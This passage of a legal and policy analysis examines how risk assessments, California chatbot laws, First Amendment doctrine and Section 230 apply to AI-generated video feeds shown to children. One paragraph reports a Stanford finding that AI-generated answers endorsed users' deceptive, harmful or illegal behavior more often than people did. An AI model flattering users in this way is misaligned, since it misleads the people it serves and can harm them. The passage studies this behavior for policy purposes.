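The panel did not rule out every assessment. It contrasted the design code with a California privacy rule that requires businesses handling the data of at least 10 million consumers to disclose figures such as the number of deletion requests they receive. It also left open whether a shorter assessment, limited to features that extend use or to sensitive personal information, would be constitutional. In *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, the ACLU of Northern California took the ruling to mean that privacy protections can satisfy the First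 Amendment if they don't depend on content.

But the panel also criticized the two questions on extended use and sensitive data as too general to help a business identify a harmful practice. A safer duty would name the features and require facts about them. For a generated feed, a company could report how long minors' sessions last, how many minors watch after midnight, how both figures changed after the latest release, and whether it trains the model on watch time. Under EPIC's model code, large companies would similarly assess their features before launch, and their public disclosures would leave out information that might trigger First Amendment protection.

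This approach leaves out the test a per-viewer feed most needs, which is how often the model makes harmful clips. To report that rate, a company must decide what counts as harmful, the judgment the panel objected to. A legislature could limit the count to material it may already ban for children, such as sexual material obscene for minors. It could also require companies to count clips that break their own published rules. That figure would be factual, but a company could improve it by loosening its rules, and a court might still see the duty as pressure on what companies publish.

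The First Amendment doesn't apply to UK regulators, so the ICO could expect companies to include a harm rate in their assessments under the Children's Code. Without one, the template's likelihood rating would mean little, because a company could call the chance of harmful clips "remote" while its model made hundreds of them a day.

### What a per-viewer feed lacks

| Assessment | What the company examines | Difficulty with a per-viewer feed |
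|---|---|---|
| Children's Code | Its use of children's data, and the likelihood and severity of each harm | The company knows the data it uses but can't know how often clips are harmful until it samples them |
| Online Safety Act | How likely children are to meet each kind of harmful content, with complaints and incidents as evidence | The Act usually doesn't apply, and there is no second viewer to complain |
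| California design code (not in effect) | Exposure to harmful content, contacts and conduct, and features that extend use | No clips exist when the assessment is due, and the clip itself may be what extends use |

Suppose a shared generated feed would show a harmful clip to 10,000 people, and 1 viewer in 200 reports such clips. On average, about 200 people see the clip before the first report. If staff then remove it quickly, most of the other 9,800 never see it. In a feed that generates each clip for a single viewer, 199 of every 200 harmful clips go unreported at the same reporting rate, and removing the reported one protects nobody else. A report can still help the company find a fault in the model if the company keeps the clip and the prompt. But a child who wants more of a certain kind of clip is unlikely to report it.

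Updates are the other difficulty. A change to a recommender's ranking reorders posts that moderators may already have checked, but a new version of a generator makes clips that nobody has checked, so an assessment of the old version is weak evidence about the new one. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of changes to the software that writes the prompts or the filter that screens the results.

Under a rule like the Online Safety Act's, a company that retrained its model every night could argue that no single night's change was significant. After three months, the model might behave very differently from the one it had assessed. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one the company assessed, instead of with the previous night's.

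Operator-made feeds are easier to assess because the company can check every clip in a small pool, or a random sample of a large one. The result stays valid until the pool changes.

### Estimating a harm rate

A company could assess a per-viewer feed by inventing viewing histories for a range of children, such as a 13-year-old who lingers on dieting videos and a 16-year-old who watches mostly football. This avoids using any real child's data. The company would run each history through the whole system, including the prompt-writing software and the filter, and save the clips that child would have seen. Reviewers would then label each clip using a written standard.

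Suppose the true share of harmful clips is $p$ and the company samples $n$ clips independently. The chance of finding no harmful clip is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the company tests 30,000 clips and finds none harmful, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harmful clips is at most about 1 in 10,000. If the service shows 10 million clips a day, up to about 1,000 of them could still be harmful. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

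| Clips sampled, none harmful | Highest compatible rate | Harmful clips a day this allows | Footage to review, at 10 seconds a clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 8 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 83 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 833 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 8,333 hours |

Watching the clips in the last row would take one person more than four years of full-time work, so a company would have to use software for most of the labeling. Reviewers would need to measure how many harmful clips the software misses. If it misses half, the 30,000-clip test allows for up to 2,000 harmful clips a day instead of 1,000.

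An average can also hide a group of children for whom the feed is much worse. If 1 percent of viewers have a history that leads the model to make a harmful clip 1 time in 200, and everyone else sees none, the overall rate is 1 in 20,000, well within the limit. A random sample of 30,000 clips would include about 300 for this group, with a 22 percent chance that none would be harmful. Yet a child in the group who watched for half an hour a day, or 180 clips, would see a harmful one almost daily. Sampling 3,000 clips for that kind of history alone would almost certainly expose the problem, so a company should oversample the profiles it has most reason to worry about.

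Testing with invented profiles only covers the cases somebody thought of. Real viewing histories would reveal others, but testing with children's records raises data protection issues. The ICO could reasonably expect a company to start with invented profiles and add anonymous patterns from actual use after launch.

### Testing whole sessions

Some harms come from a series of clips rather than any single one. One video about a healthy breakfast is harmless, but 150 videos about eating less in one evening may harm a 14-year-old. In a per-viewer feed, each clip depends on how the viewer reacted to earlier ones, so the feed can drift toward a subject in a way that sampling clips separately would never reveal.

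The company could test for drift by writing software that simulates a child viewer. The software would finish clips on certain subjects, swipe past others and continue for 180 clips. Reviewers would check how far the feed had narrowed and whether the later clips were more extreme than the early ones. They would also need to check what happened when the simulated child tried to change the subject or came back the next day.

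Testing whole sessions takes many more clips than testing single clips. The 30,000 clips in the earlier example amount to only about 167 half-hour sessions. If none of those sessions goes badly, the true rate of bad sessions could still be as high as about 1 in 56, by the same formula. A service showing 10 million clips a day in half-hour sessions has about 55,600 sessions, so roughly 1,000 a day could go badly, and each of those might contain many harmful clips. Clips within a session also resemble one another, so 30,000 of them are weaker evidence about single clips than 30,000 independent samples would be.

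Simulated viewers also stop whenever their programmers tell them to, so only a human trial can show whether people would find the feed hard to leave.

Researchers and regulators have tried parts of this approach on chatbots. Ofcom, for example, relied on test accounts to audit X and Grok, and it found a gap in X's age gate that appeared only under specific conditions. A test of a few isolated items could easily miss such a fault.

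Stanford computer scientists found that AI-generated answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often on average than answers from a large group of people, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). A company could usefully make a similar comparison by sampling its per-viewer feed and a recommender feed with the same invented profiles. This would show whether generating clips had made things worse or merely reproduced an existing problem. Neither Ofcom's work nor the Stanford study measured how often a generated feed harms children.

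### California's chatbot laws

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Operators must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal statements. From July 2027 they must also file yearly reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including the number of times they referred users to crisis services. The law does not require a risk assessment, but a yearly count of referrals resembles the factual reporting that the Ninth Circuit contrasted with the design code.

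Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, but dropped it after child safety advocates and other groups criticized it. The legislature passed SB 1119 instead, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

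From July 1, 2027, California's SB 1119 requires an operator that allows children to use its chatbot to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially modified version, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" the chatbot's "functionality or performance". Newsom's office instead described the assessments as annual, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026). Assessment before each such release would suit a generated feed better than annual assessment, because the risk changes when the model does. But a chatbot that is already available in July 2027 and never changes would apparently need no assessment.

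The assessment must summarize the results of any evaluation of four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must also describe its test methods and, if it relies only on public benchmarks, justify that choice. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

An earlier version, the June text that the Assembly committee analyzed, was much closer to the sampling described above. It would have required operators to assess the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, and data from actual use, but legislators dropped all three requirements. An operator might therefore comply by summarizing tests of single replies, even if its chatbot became dangerous only after an hour of conversation.

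The change may help the law in court. An operator now reports what its tests found and is not expressly required to state how likely harm is. The harms also come from the operator's own product, whereas the design code made companies judge what other people had posted. But operators must still decide what counts as severe psychological harm and act on their findings, so a challenger could use much of the 2024 reasoning.

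Adam's Law also requires independent audits. The first is due by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's release if that is later, and operators must repeat them every two years. They also need one before releasing a modification that their own assessment shows to be riskier. The statute contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on September 9. If AB 1405 takes effect on time, the shorter version, which omits detailed rules on auditors' independence, will apply. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, so a start-up with a popular talking feed could go years without one.

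Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over harm from failures in crisis support, default settings or safeguards against harmful replies, but not over a missing risk assessment. SB 243's specific protections for minors end on January 1, 2027, six months before most of their replacements begin.

### Whether a feed can be a companion chatbot

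Both laws define a companion chatbot as an AI system that has a "natural language interface", gives "adaptive, human-like responses" to user inputs, and can meet users' social needs (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). The definition mentions humanlike features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several interactions as ways of meeting those needs.

| Per-viewer feed | How it fits the definition | Likely result |
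|---|---|---|
| Silent clips, and the viewer only swipes | No language interface and no humanlike reply | Not covered |
| Viewer types requests and receives clips | Has a language interface, but most clips are not humanlike replies | Probably not covered, unless the model can also play a companion |
| A recurring character talks to a viewer who can only swipe | Seems human and may sustain a relationship, but the viewer can't use language | Arguable |
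| A recurring character answers the viewer and remembers earlier talks | Meets every part | Covered |

The feed with typed requests is a closer case than it looks because the definition depends on what a system can do. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that a chatbot can meet the definition without being designed for companionship, as long as it can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs when prompted. A feed that usually generates surfing corgis might therefore qualify if a lonely child could type "be my friend" and get a character who talked back and remembered the child the next day. The operator could avoid this by blocking such requests or deleting the history.

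When a character speaks but the viewer can only swipe, the operator would argue that a natural language interface must also let the viewer use language. A regulator could reply that the character's speech is part of the interface and that a swipe counts as user input, since the definition doesn't limit inputs to words. The operator's reading is probably better, because people ordinarily understand a chatbot as something they can chat with. The law also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, which would cover some of the talking toys users might make in Pocket.

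A feed that meets the definition would face stricter content rules than any feed law imposes. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return frequently, praising a child excessively or claiming a special understanding of the child. A character who ended each clip by urging a child to come back tomorrow would probably violate these rules, but a cliffhanger in a silent clip would not.

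The law's limit on memory would have less effect. By default, a chatbot may not use a child's earlier conversations in later ones, though operators can relax this rule for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective safeguards. Viewing history is not a conversation in the ordinary sense, so the feed could arguably keep using a child's past swipes to choose what the character does next.

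## Whether a generated feed is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, so companies challenge feed laws by arguing that a feed is their speech. In August 2026 a federal judge rejected that argument for the feeds of Meta, TikTok and YouTube because, in his view, they only relay other people's posts. His reasoning also fits feeds of clips that users prompt and share, but it fits poorly when the company's own model makes every clip. Such a company has a stronger claim to be speaking, but it would probably lose the protection of Section 230, which covers only what others post.

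### How hard a test the state must pass

A state can easily defend a law that restricts only conduct, such as a safety rule for car brakes, because courts ask little more than whether legislators had a rational reason for it. Laws that restrict speech are harder to defend. If a law applies regardless of what people say, courts use intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to tailor the law to an important goal but tolerates an imperfect fit. If the law depends on what they say, courts use strict scrutiny, and California's risk-assessment duty failed that test in 2024.

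The Ninth Circuit's September 2025 review of two default settings in SB 976 shows how much the outcome depends on the test a court applies. One setting hid the number of likes on posts in a minor's feed. The panel noted that a platform could still show the minor a post, and presumably say that others had reacted to it, but could not give the number. The rule therefore depended on the content of the message, and it failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters instead.

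The other setting made minors' accounts private, so that only their connections could see their posts. Minors could still post anything they liked, so the panel applied intermediate scrutiny. It declined to block the setting, reasoning that minors who can't seek the approval of a worldwide audience will probably spend less time on the platform.

If a personalized feed is not speech, California doesn't have to pass either test. Most of the litigation over SB 976 has been about whether these feeds are speech.

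### What the Supreme Court left open

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority, discussing the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube, said that a platform makes expressive choices, much as a newspaper editor does, when it builds a feed by applying its own content standards. Under the First Amendment, the majority said, the government may not replace those choices with its own.

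In a footnote, the majority declined to address feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", giving people what they appear to want without regard to independent content standards.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about automation. She asked what should happen if an algorithm simply showed each user whatever it predicted that user would like. *Is an algorithmic feed 'speech'?* (Baughman, 2026) discusses another of her examples, in which a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove hateful posts. Barrett suggested that technology could weaken the connection between what a platform removes and a human being's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

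Her doubt applies more strongly to an AI tool that makes posts, because owners who ask it to make whatever a viewer will finish haven't specified any content they favor or oppose. Owners who ask a model to remove hateful posts have at least named what they object to.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, pointed out that even the researchers who build AI models often can't explain the models' decisions. In all, four of the nine justices signed opinions questioning how far automated decisions express anybody's views, but none of those opinions settled the point.

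### The first challenge to SB 976

NetChoice sued over SB 976 in November 2024, and Judge Edward Davila ruled on December 31, the day before the law was to take effect. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) blocked the limits on notifications and a duty to publish yearly figures about minors, but not the feed restrictions. NetChoice brought a facial challenge, so it had to show that most of the feeds the law covers are expressive, but it offered little evidence about how most of them work.

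Davila nonetheless wrote that if people design an algorithm to recommend posts that users will find interesting, the feed probably does convey that message. He found it harder to see a message in an algorithm designed to maximize time on the platform, because it promotes any post that keeps people there, whether the algorithm's creator agrees with it or detests it.

He also described an AI system that removes posts promoting self-harm. At first it reflects the judgments of the people who labeled its training examples. As it learns unsupervised from other data, it reflects more of its own "judgment" (his quotation marks), and it becomes harder to say that it carries out a human choice. A video generator could change in the same way. It first imitates videos that people made, and training on watch time then moves it toward clips that nobody at the company would have thought of.

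NetChoice also argued that the law cut users off from speech, since people can't find most posts without recommendations. Davila replied that, by this logic, library books would be inaccessible unless a librarian recommended them.

The Ninth Circuit put the whole law on hold during the appeal, then affirmed nearly all of Davila's ruling on September 9, 2025. The panel described a spectrum from algorithms that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences back to them. The more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive. Placing a feed on this spectrum requires evidence about that feed, so the panel held that NetChoice could not bring as-applied challenges to the feed restrictions on its members' behalf. In a footnote, the panel called artificial intelligence "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own".

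NetChoice also argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague. The panel disagreed, because SB 976 defines "addictive feed" without relying on the word "addictive". Phrases such as "significant part" might produce close cases, but they give companies fair notice.

Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately on November 13, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that the law stopped it from showing teenagers the compilations that *Moody* protects. Google argued that its recommendations express its view of what is relevant, valuable and appropriate for each user.

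### The August 2026 order

The three cases went back to Davila, who could now examine each company's feed. On August 5, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied all three requests to block the feed restrictions.

Each company said its feed conveyed a message, which Davila summarized as "we think you will find this content interesting". He held that this was not an expressive message and called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The companies pointed out that their employees had designed the systems and chosen their goals. Davila answered that human involvement can't give a message to something that lacks one.

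The state's lawyer had argued that the companies convey "____" because they think whatever fills the blank will interest the user, but they don't fill it themselves. On this view, which Davila adopted, editorial judgment lies in filling in the blank. A company exercises that judgment when it removes nudity, because people decided that they did not want nudity on the platform, but not when its software shows somebody cat videos, because its executives need not have an opinion about cats.

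The companies also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug makers from using doctors' prescribing records to target sales pitches. They argued that personalization likewise uses information about an audience to improve a message. Davila accepted that such information can make a message more compelling, but found that the feeds had no message to improve.

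The companies argued in the alternative that the law violated their users' right to receive information. Davila rejected this argument because SB 976 removes nothing from the platforms, so minors can still search for any post.

YouTube argued that the default one-hour limit and the control over a child's default feed were vague, but only because of the words "verified parent". Davila looked up "verify" in a legal dictionary and found the phrase clear enough. He did not consider the phrase "information provided by the user", so the order doesn't settle whether a child's typed request may shape the opening feed.

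The ruling is preliminary, and Davila wrote that further evidence could show the provisions to be unconstitutional. It is also in tension with his 2024 opinion, in which he thought that a feed designed to recommend interesting posts probably conveys a message. He did not discuss that passage in 2026. The companies can argue on appeal that his earlier view was correct.

### The appeal and the suits against AB 1709

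Davila later refused to suspend enforcement while the companies appealed, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. On September 10 the companies urged the Ninth Circuit to block the law (MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). California replied on October 6 that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children" (MediaPost's *California To Court*, 2026). That argument supports the law under either kind of scrutiny, but California needs it only if the appeals court decides that the feeds are speech.

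EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation filed a joint brief on teenagers' rights, which the litigation had mostly neglected. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, explains EFF's position that SB 976 keeps young people from using tools that bring them other users' speech. EFF had similarly argued in February 2025 that the law burdens minors' ability to communicate and to find what others have said. Davila's answer about searching is only partly convincing here, because a teenager can search for a topic they already know about, but a recommendation may show them one they have never heard of.

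Baughman describes a broader objection from some critics, who argue that choosing how to deliver speech is itself an editorial decision, whatever the algorithm does, and that judges should not decide which delivery methods are expressive enough to deserve protection. On this view, Davila's distinction gives the government too much power. The objection is reasonable, but accepting it would extend the First Amendment to almost any automated sorting of other people's words, and *Moody* left open whether the First Amendment reaches that far.

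On November 4 the same three companies sued to block AB 1709, California's restriction on addictive features for under-16s. *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google filed in San Jose, Meta in San Francisco and TikTok in Los Angeles, and that the law is due to take effect on January 1. The companies argue that the law violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230. Google also said that laws like this break the systems it has built to help children find suitable videos. *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) and *Meta, Google and TikTok Sue to Block California Law Protecting Minors* (Patton, 2026) also cover the suits.

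AB 1709 may be harder to defend than SB 976 because parents can't consent to the features it bans. But its autoplay rule applies to videos on any subject, so it resembles the private-account setting more than the ban on showing like counts. If a court treats autoplay as speech at all, it would probably use intermediate scrutiny.

### Testing the order's premises on generated feeds

Neither SB 976 nor New York's SAFE for Kids Act covers most feeds made by the company's own model, so courts may first consider those feeds under AB 1709's autoplay rule or a future statute. Davila's reasoning would be an obvious starting point, but it depends on several facts about recommender feeds that do not always hold for generated ones.

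**Other people supply the posts.** Davila agreed with the state that the feeds are "dumb pipes" that emit what they are fed. That description still fits a shared generated feed such as Vibes, where users supply the clips, but in an operator-made feed the operator supplies them all. In a per-viewer feed, the viewer supplies only data. A recommender can only show a cat lover existing cat videos, while a generator determines what the cat looks like, what it does and how the clip ends.

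**The company leaves the blank empty.** When staff decide to make a series about a clumsy cat, they fill in the blank by Davila's own test, even if they chose cats because cats were popular last week. Television programs are speech even when executives choose them for ratings.

A feed generated for each viewer is harder to classify, because the company's model makes the clip but no employee chose it. The company would argue that it supplies the content whenever its model produces something. The state would respond that, under the argument Davila adopted, editorial judgment lies in what a company is "actually choosing to convey", and nobody at the company chose to convey this clip.

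The Ninth Circuit's spectrum helps distinguish some of these feeds. Suppose one company instructs its model to make gentle, funny stories in which characters settle their quarrels, and writes a matching style guide. Another instructs its model only to maximize the chance that the viewer finishes the clip. The first company has a better claim to be speaking because it has given much more editorial direction, although a viewer might find both feeds equally hard to leave.

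SB 976 leaves platforms free to remove posts under their own rules, and Davila found that they do this separately from personalizing the feed. In a generator, the company's rules and whatever the model learned from watch time may be part of the same trained model, so a judge could not simply set one aside. A law restricting the model's inputs would avoid this difficulty, because the company could stop giving the model a child's viewing history without changing its rules about violence or nudity. Davila suggested in 2024 that a law burdens speech only incidentally if a company can easily remove the user-activity part of its system. That reasoning supports limits on the use of viewing data more than it supports a ban on training the model to hold attention.

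Minors can find the same content by searching when a generated feed is shared, and could do so when the feed is operator-made if the operator lists its clips. They cannot when the feed is generated per viewer, because if the company may not use a viewer's history, the clips it would have made from that history never exist. The viewer can request something similar, but cannot request a clip that nobody has thought of.

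### If the operator is speaking

An operator that counts as the speaker could rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games communicate ideas, as books and films do, through characters, dialogue, plot, music and the player's interaction with a virtual world. It applied strict scrutiny, and California failed partly because its studies showed at best a correlation between violent games and aggression.

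An operator-made feed fits *Brown* easily, since software helps make most films and games. The comparison to games also supports protecting a per-viewer feed. Some games build their levels from rules and random numbers, so the designers never see most of what players see, yet few people would deny that such a game is speech. The state would answer that the designers wrote the rules and drew the characters, while the operator of a generator may have supplied little more than a goal. A feed with a recurring cast and a house style is closer to a game than a feed that can generate anything.

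*Brown* would also threaten SB 976's reliance on parental consent. The Court wrote that minors' right to receive speech does not depend on their parents' permission. Davila found in 2024 that *Brown* shows only that courts are skeptical of speech restrictions based on age, and he noted that the Supreme Court has upheld some. But he could treat *Brown* as a minor obstacle partly because he doubted the feeds were speech.

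*Sorrell* would be a much better precedent for the company if each generated clip were the company's speech. Davila distinguished the case on the ground that a recommender feed has no message for the data to improve. A generated feed would then have a message, and a law against using a child's history to tailor its clips would look more like the Vermont law struck down in *Sorrell*.

The state could still win. Vermont had singled out marketing by drug makers, while a rule that companies may not use children's viewing data to make videos would apply to videos on any subject. A court could therefore treat it as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. A rule limited to AI-generated videos would treat some speakers differently, but in the SB 976 case the Ninth Circuit held that such a distinction is a problem only if it reflects a preference about content.

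A ban on unresolved endings would be much harder to defend, because an inspector would have to watch a clip's story to know whether it broke the rule. A court would probably apply strict scrutiny and ask for evidence that such endings harm children. A state could not provide that evidence today, because the trials described earlier tested removing personalized feeds, and none tested generated clips.

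### If nobody is speaking

The best-known ruling on generated output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, issued in Florida in May 2025. The mother of a 14-year-old Character.AI user sued the company after his suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. But she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech.

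The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and she did not hold that generated output can never be speech. But the ruling shows that a judge may require a company to explain where the human expression is. The operator of a per-viewer feed might find this harder than Character.AI did, since people who design a chatbot character at least write its personality.

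Even if a court found that nobody is speaking through a generated feed, the viewer would still have a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign political mail, whatever rights the senders had. The Court has also written that freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker, which suggests that a viewer has no claim if there is no speaker. But a viewer could rely on *Lamont* without first proving that the company or its model has a right to speak.

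It would also be strange if the First Amendment did not apply to generated clips at all. Suppose a state banned video models from showing the governor in an unflattering light. A court would surely strike that law down, perhaps by treating the company as the speaker or by relying on the viewers' rights. Viewers challenging a design duty could also rely on their own rights, but this would help them much less. A rule against using a child's history to make clips, for example, would still let the child ask for a clip on any subject.

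EFF's argument for teenagers is weaker here than in the SB 976 appeal because it depends on teenagers being able to find other people's speech and communicate with them. A feed that nobody else can see has no posts from other teenagers and nobody to reply to.

### What Section 230 covers

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. Its main provision bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A newspaper that prints a reader's libel can be liable for it, but a website that hosts the same libel usually isn't.

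The words "in part" are a problem for generated feeds because a user who posts a prompted clip is partly responsible for it, and so is the company whose model made every frame. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and the same test gives sensible results here. If a user asks for a clip in which a named neighbor steals a bicycle, the accusation came from the user, and the company has a fair argument for protection. If the user asks only for a funny clip about the neighbor and the model invents the theft, the accusation came from the company.

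The protection is weaker still when no user writes a prompt. In an operator-made feed, or a per-viewer feed where software writes the prompts, no other person has provided the clip. A viewer's swipes are information, but a lawsuit would be about the clip. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked during a 2023 oral argument about YouTube's recommendations that Section 230 does not protect content an AI generates itself. The remark has no legal force, but it matches the statute's wording.

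Section 230 is also becoming less useful to companies with recommender feeds. On August 6, 2026, the day after Davila's order, a New Mexico trial court ruled in the state's case against Meta that Section 230 does not protect product design, algorithms and engagement features, Crowell & Moring reports. The Ninth Circuit refused that month to hear an early appeal by Meta in the federal social media cases, holding that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*). Companies may therefore have to go through a trial before they benefit from Section 230.

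Plaintiffs suing over recommender feeds usually challenge the design, because Section 230 still protects the company from claims about the posts. Someone harmed by a generated clip could sue over the clip itself. The company would then invoke the First Amendment, and courts have generally rejected negligence suits against the makers of films and games over the ideas in them. That defense applies only if the clip is somebody's speech.

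### Losing both protections

Recent rulings have denied TikTok's recommendations both Section 230 and First Amendment protection, although lawyers have often assumed that a company keeps one or the other. On that assumption, Section 230 should cover a feed that is other people's speech, and the First Amendment should cover one that is the company's own. In 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, reasoned from *Moody* that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. Two years later, Davila held that TikTok's recommendations were not its expression, so the First Amendment did not protect them either.

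For generated clips, the outcome depends on who counts as the author.

| Author of the clip | SB 976 (personalized feed) | Section 230 | First Amendment claim by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who typed the prompt | Usually applies | Covers the company unless its model added the harmful part | Weak under Davila's order |
| The company | Doesn't apply | Doesn't cover the company | Strong |
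| Nobody | Doesn't apply | Doesn't cover the company, since nobody else provided the clip | Weak, except through its viewers' right to receive |

A company has reasons to argue for a different row in each lawsuit. If someone sues it for defamation, it would want the user to be the author, but if a state restricts its feed, it would want to be the author itself. It might win both cases, since they would be in different courts and perhaps about different clips, but its opponent in each would quote its briefs from the other.

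Crowell & Moring warns that a feature that adds to users' content or creates new output may lose both Section 230 and First Amendment protection. The warning is well founded for Section 230 but less so for the First Amendment, because the firm also accepts that content becomes more clearly the platform's speech as the platform contributes more to it. New output should therefore strengthen a speech claim. The company loses both protections only in the last row of the table, and a court would have to go further than Conway did in *Garcia* to put it in that row.

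The firm advises companies to keep generative features separate from recommendation engines in both design and documentation. Meta could do this in Vibes, where the tool that makes a clip is already separate from the software that ranks it, but the operator of a feed generated for each viewer could not, because the same system creates and recommends the content.
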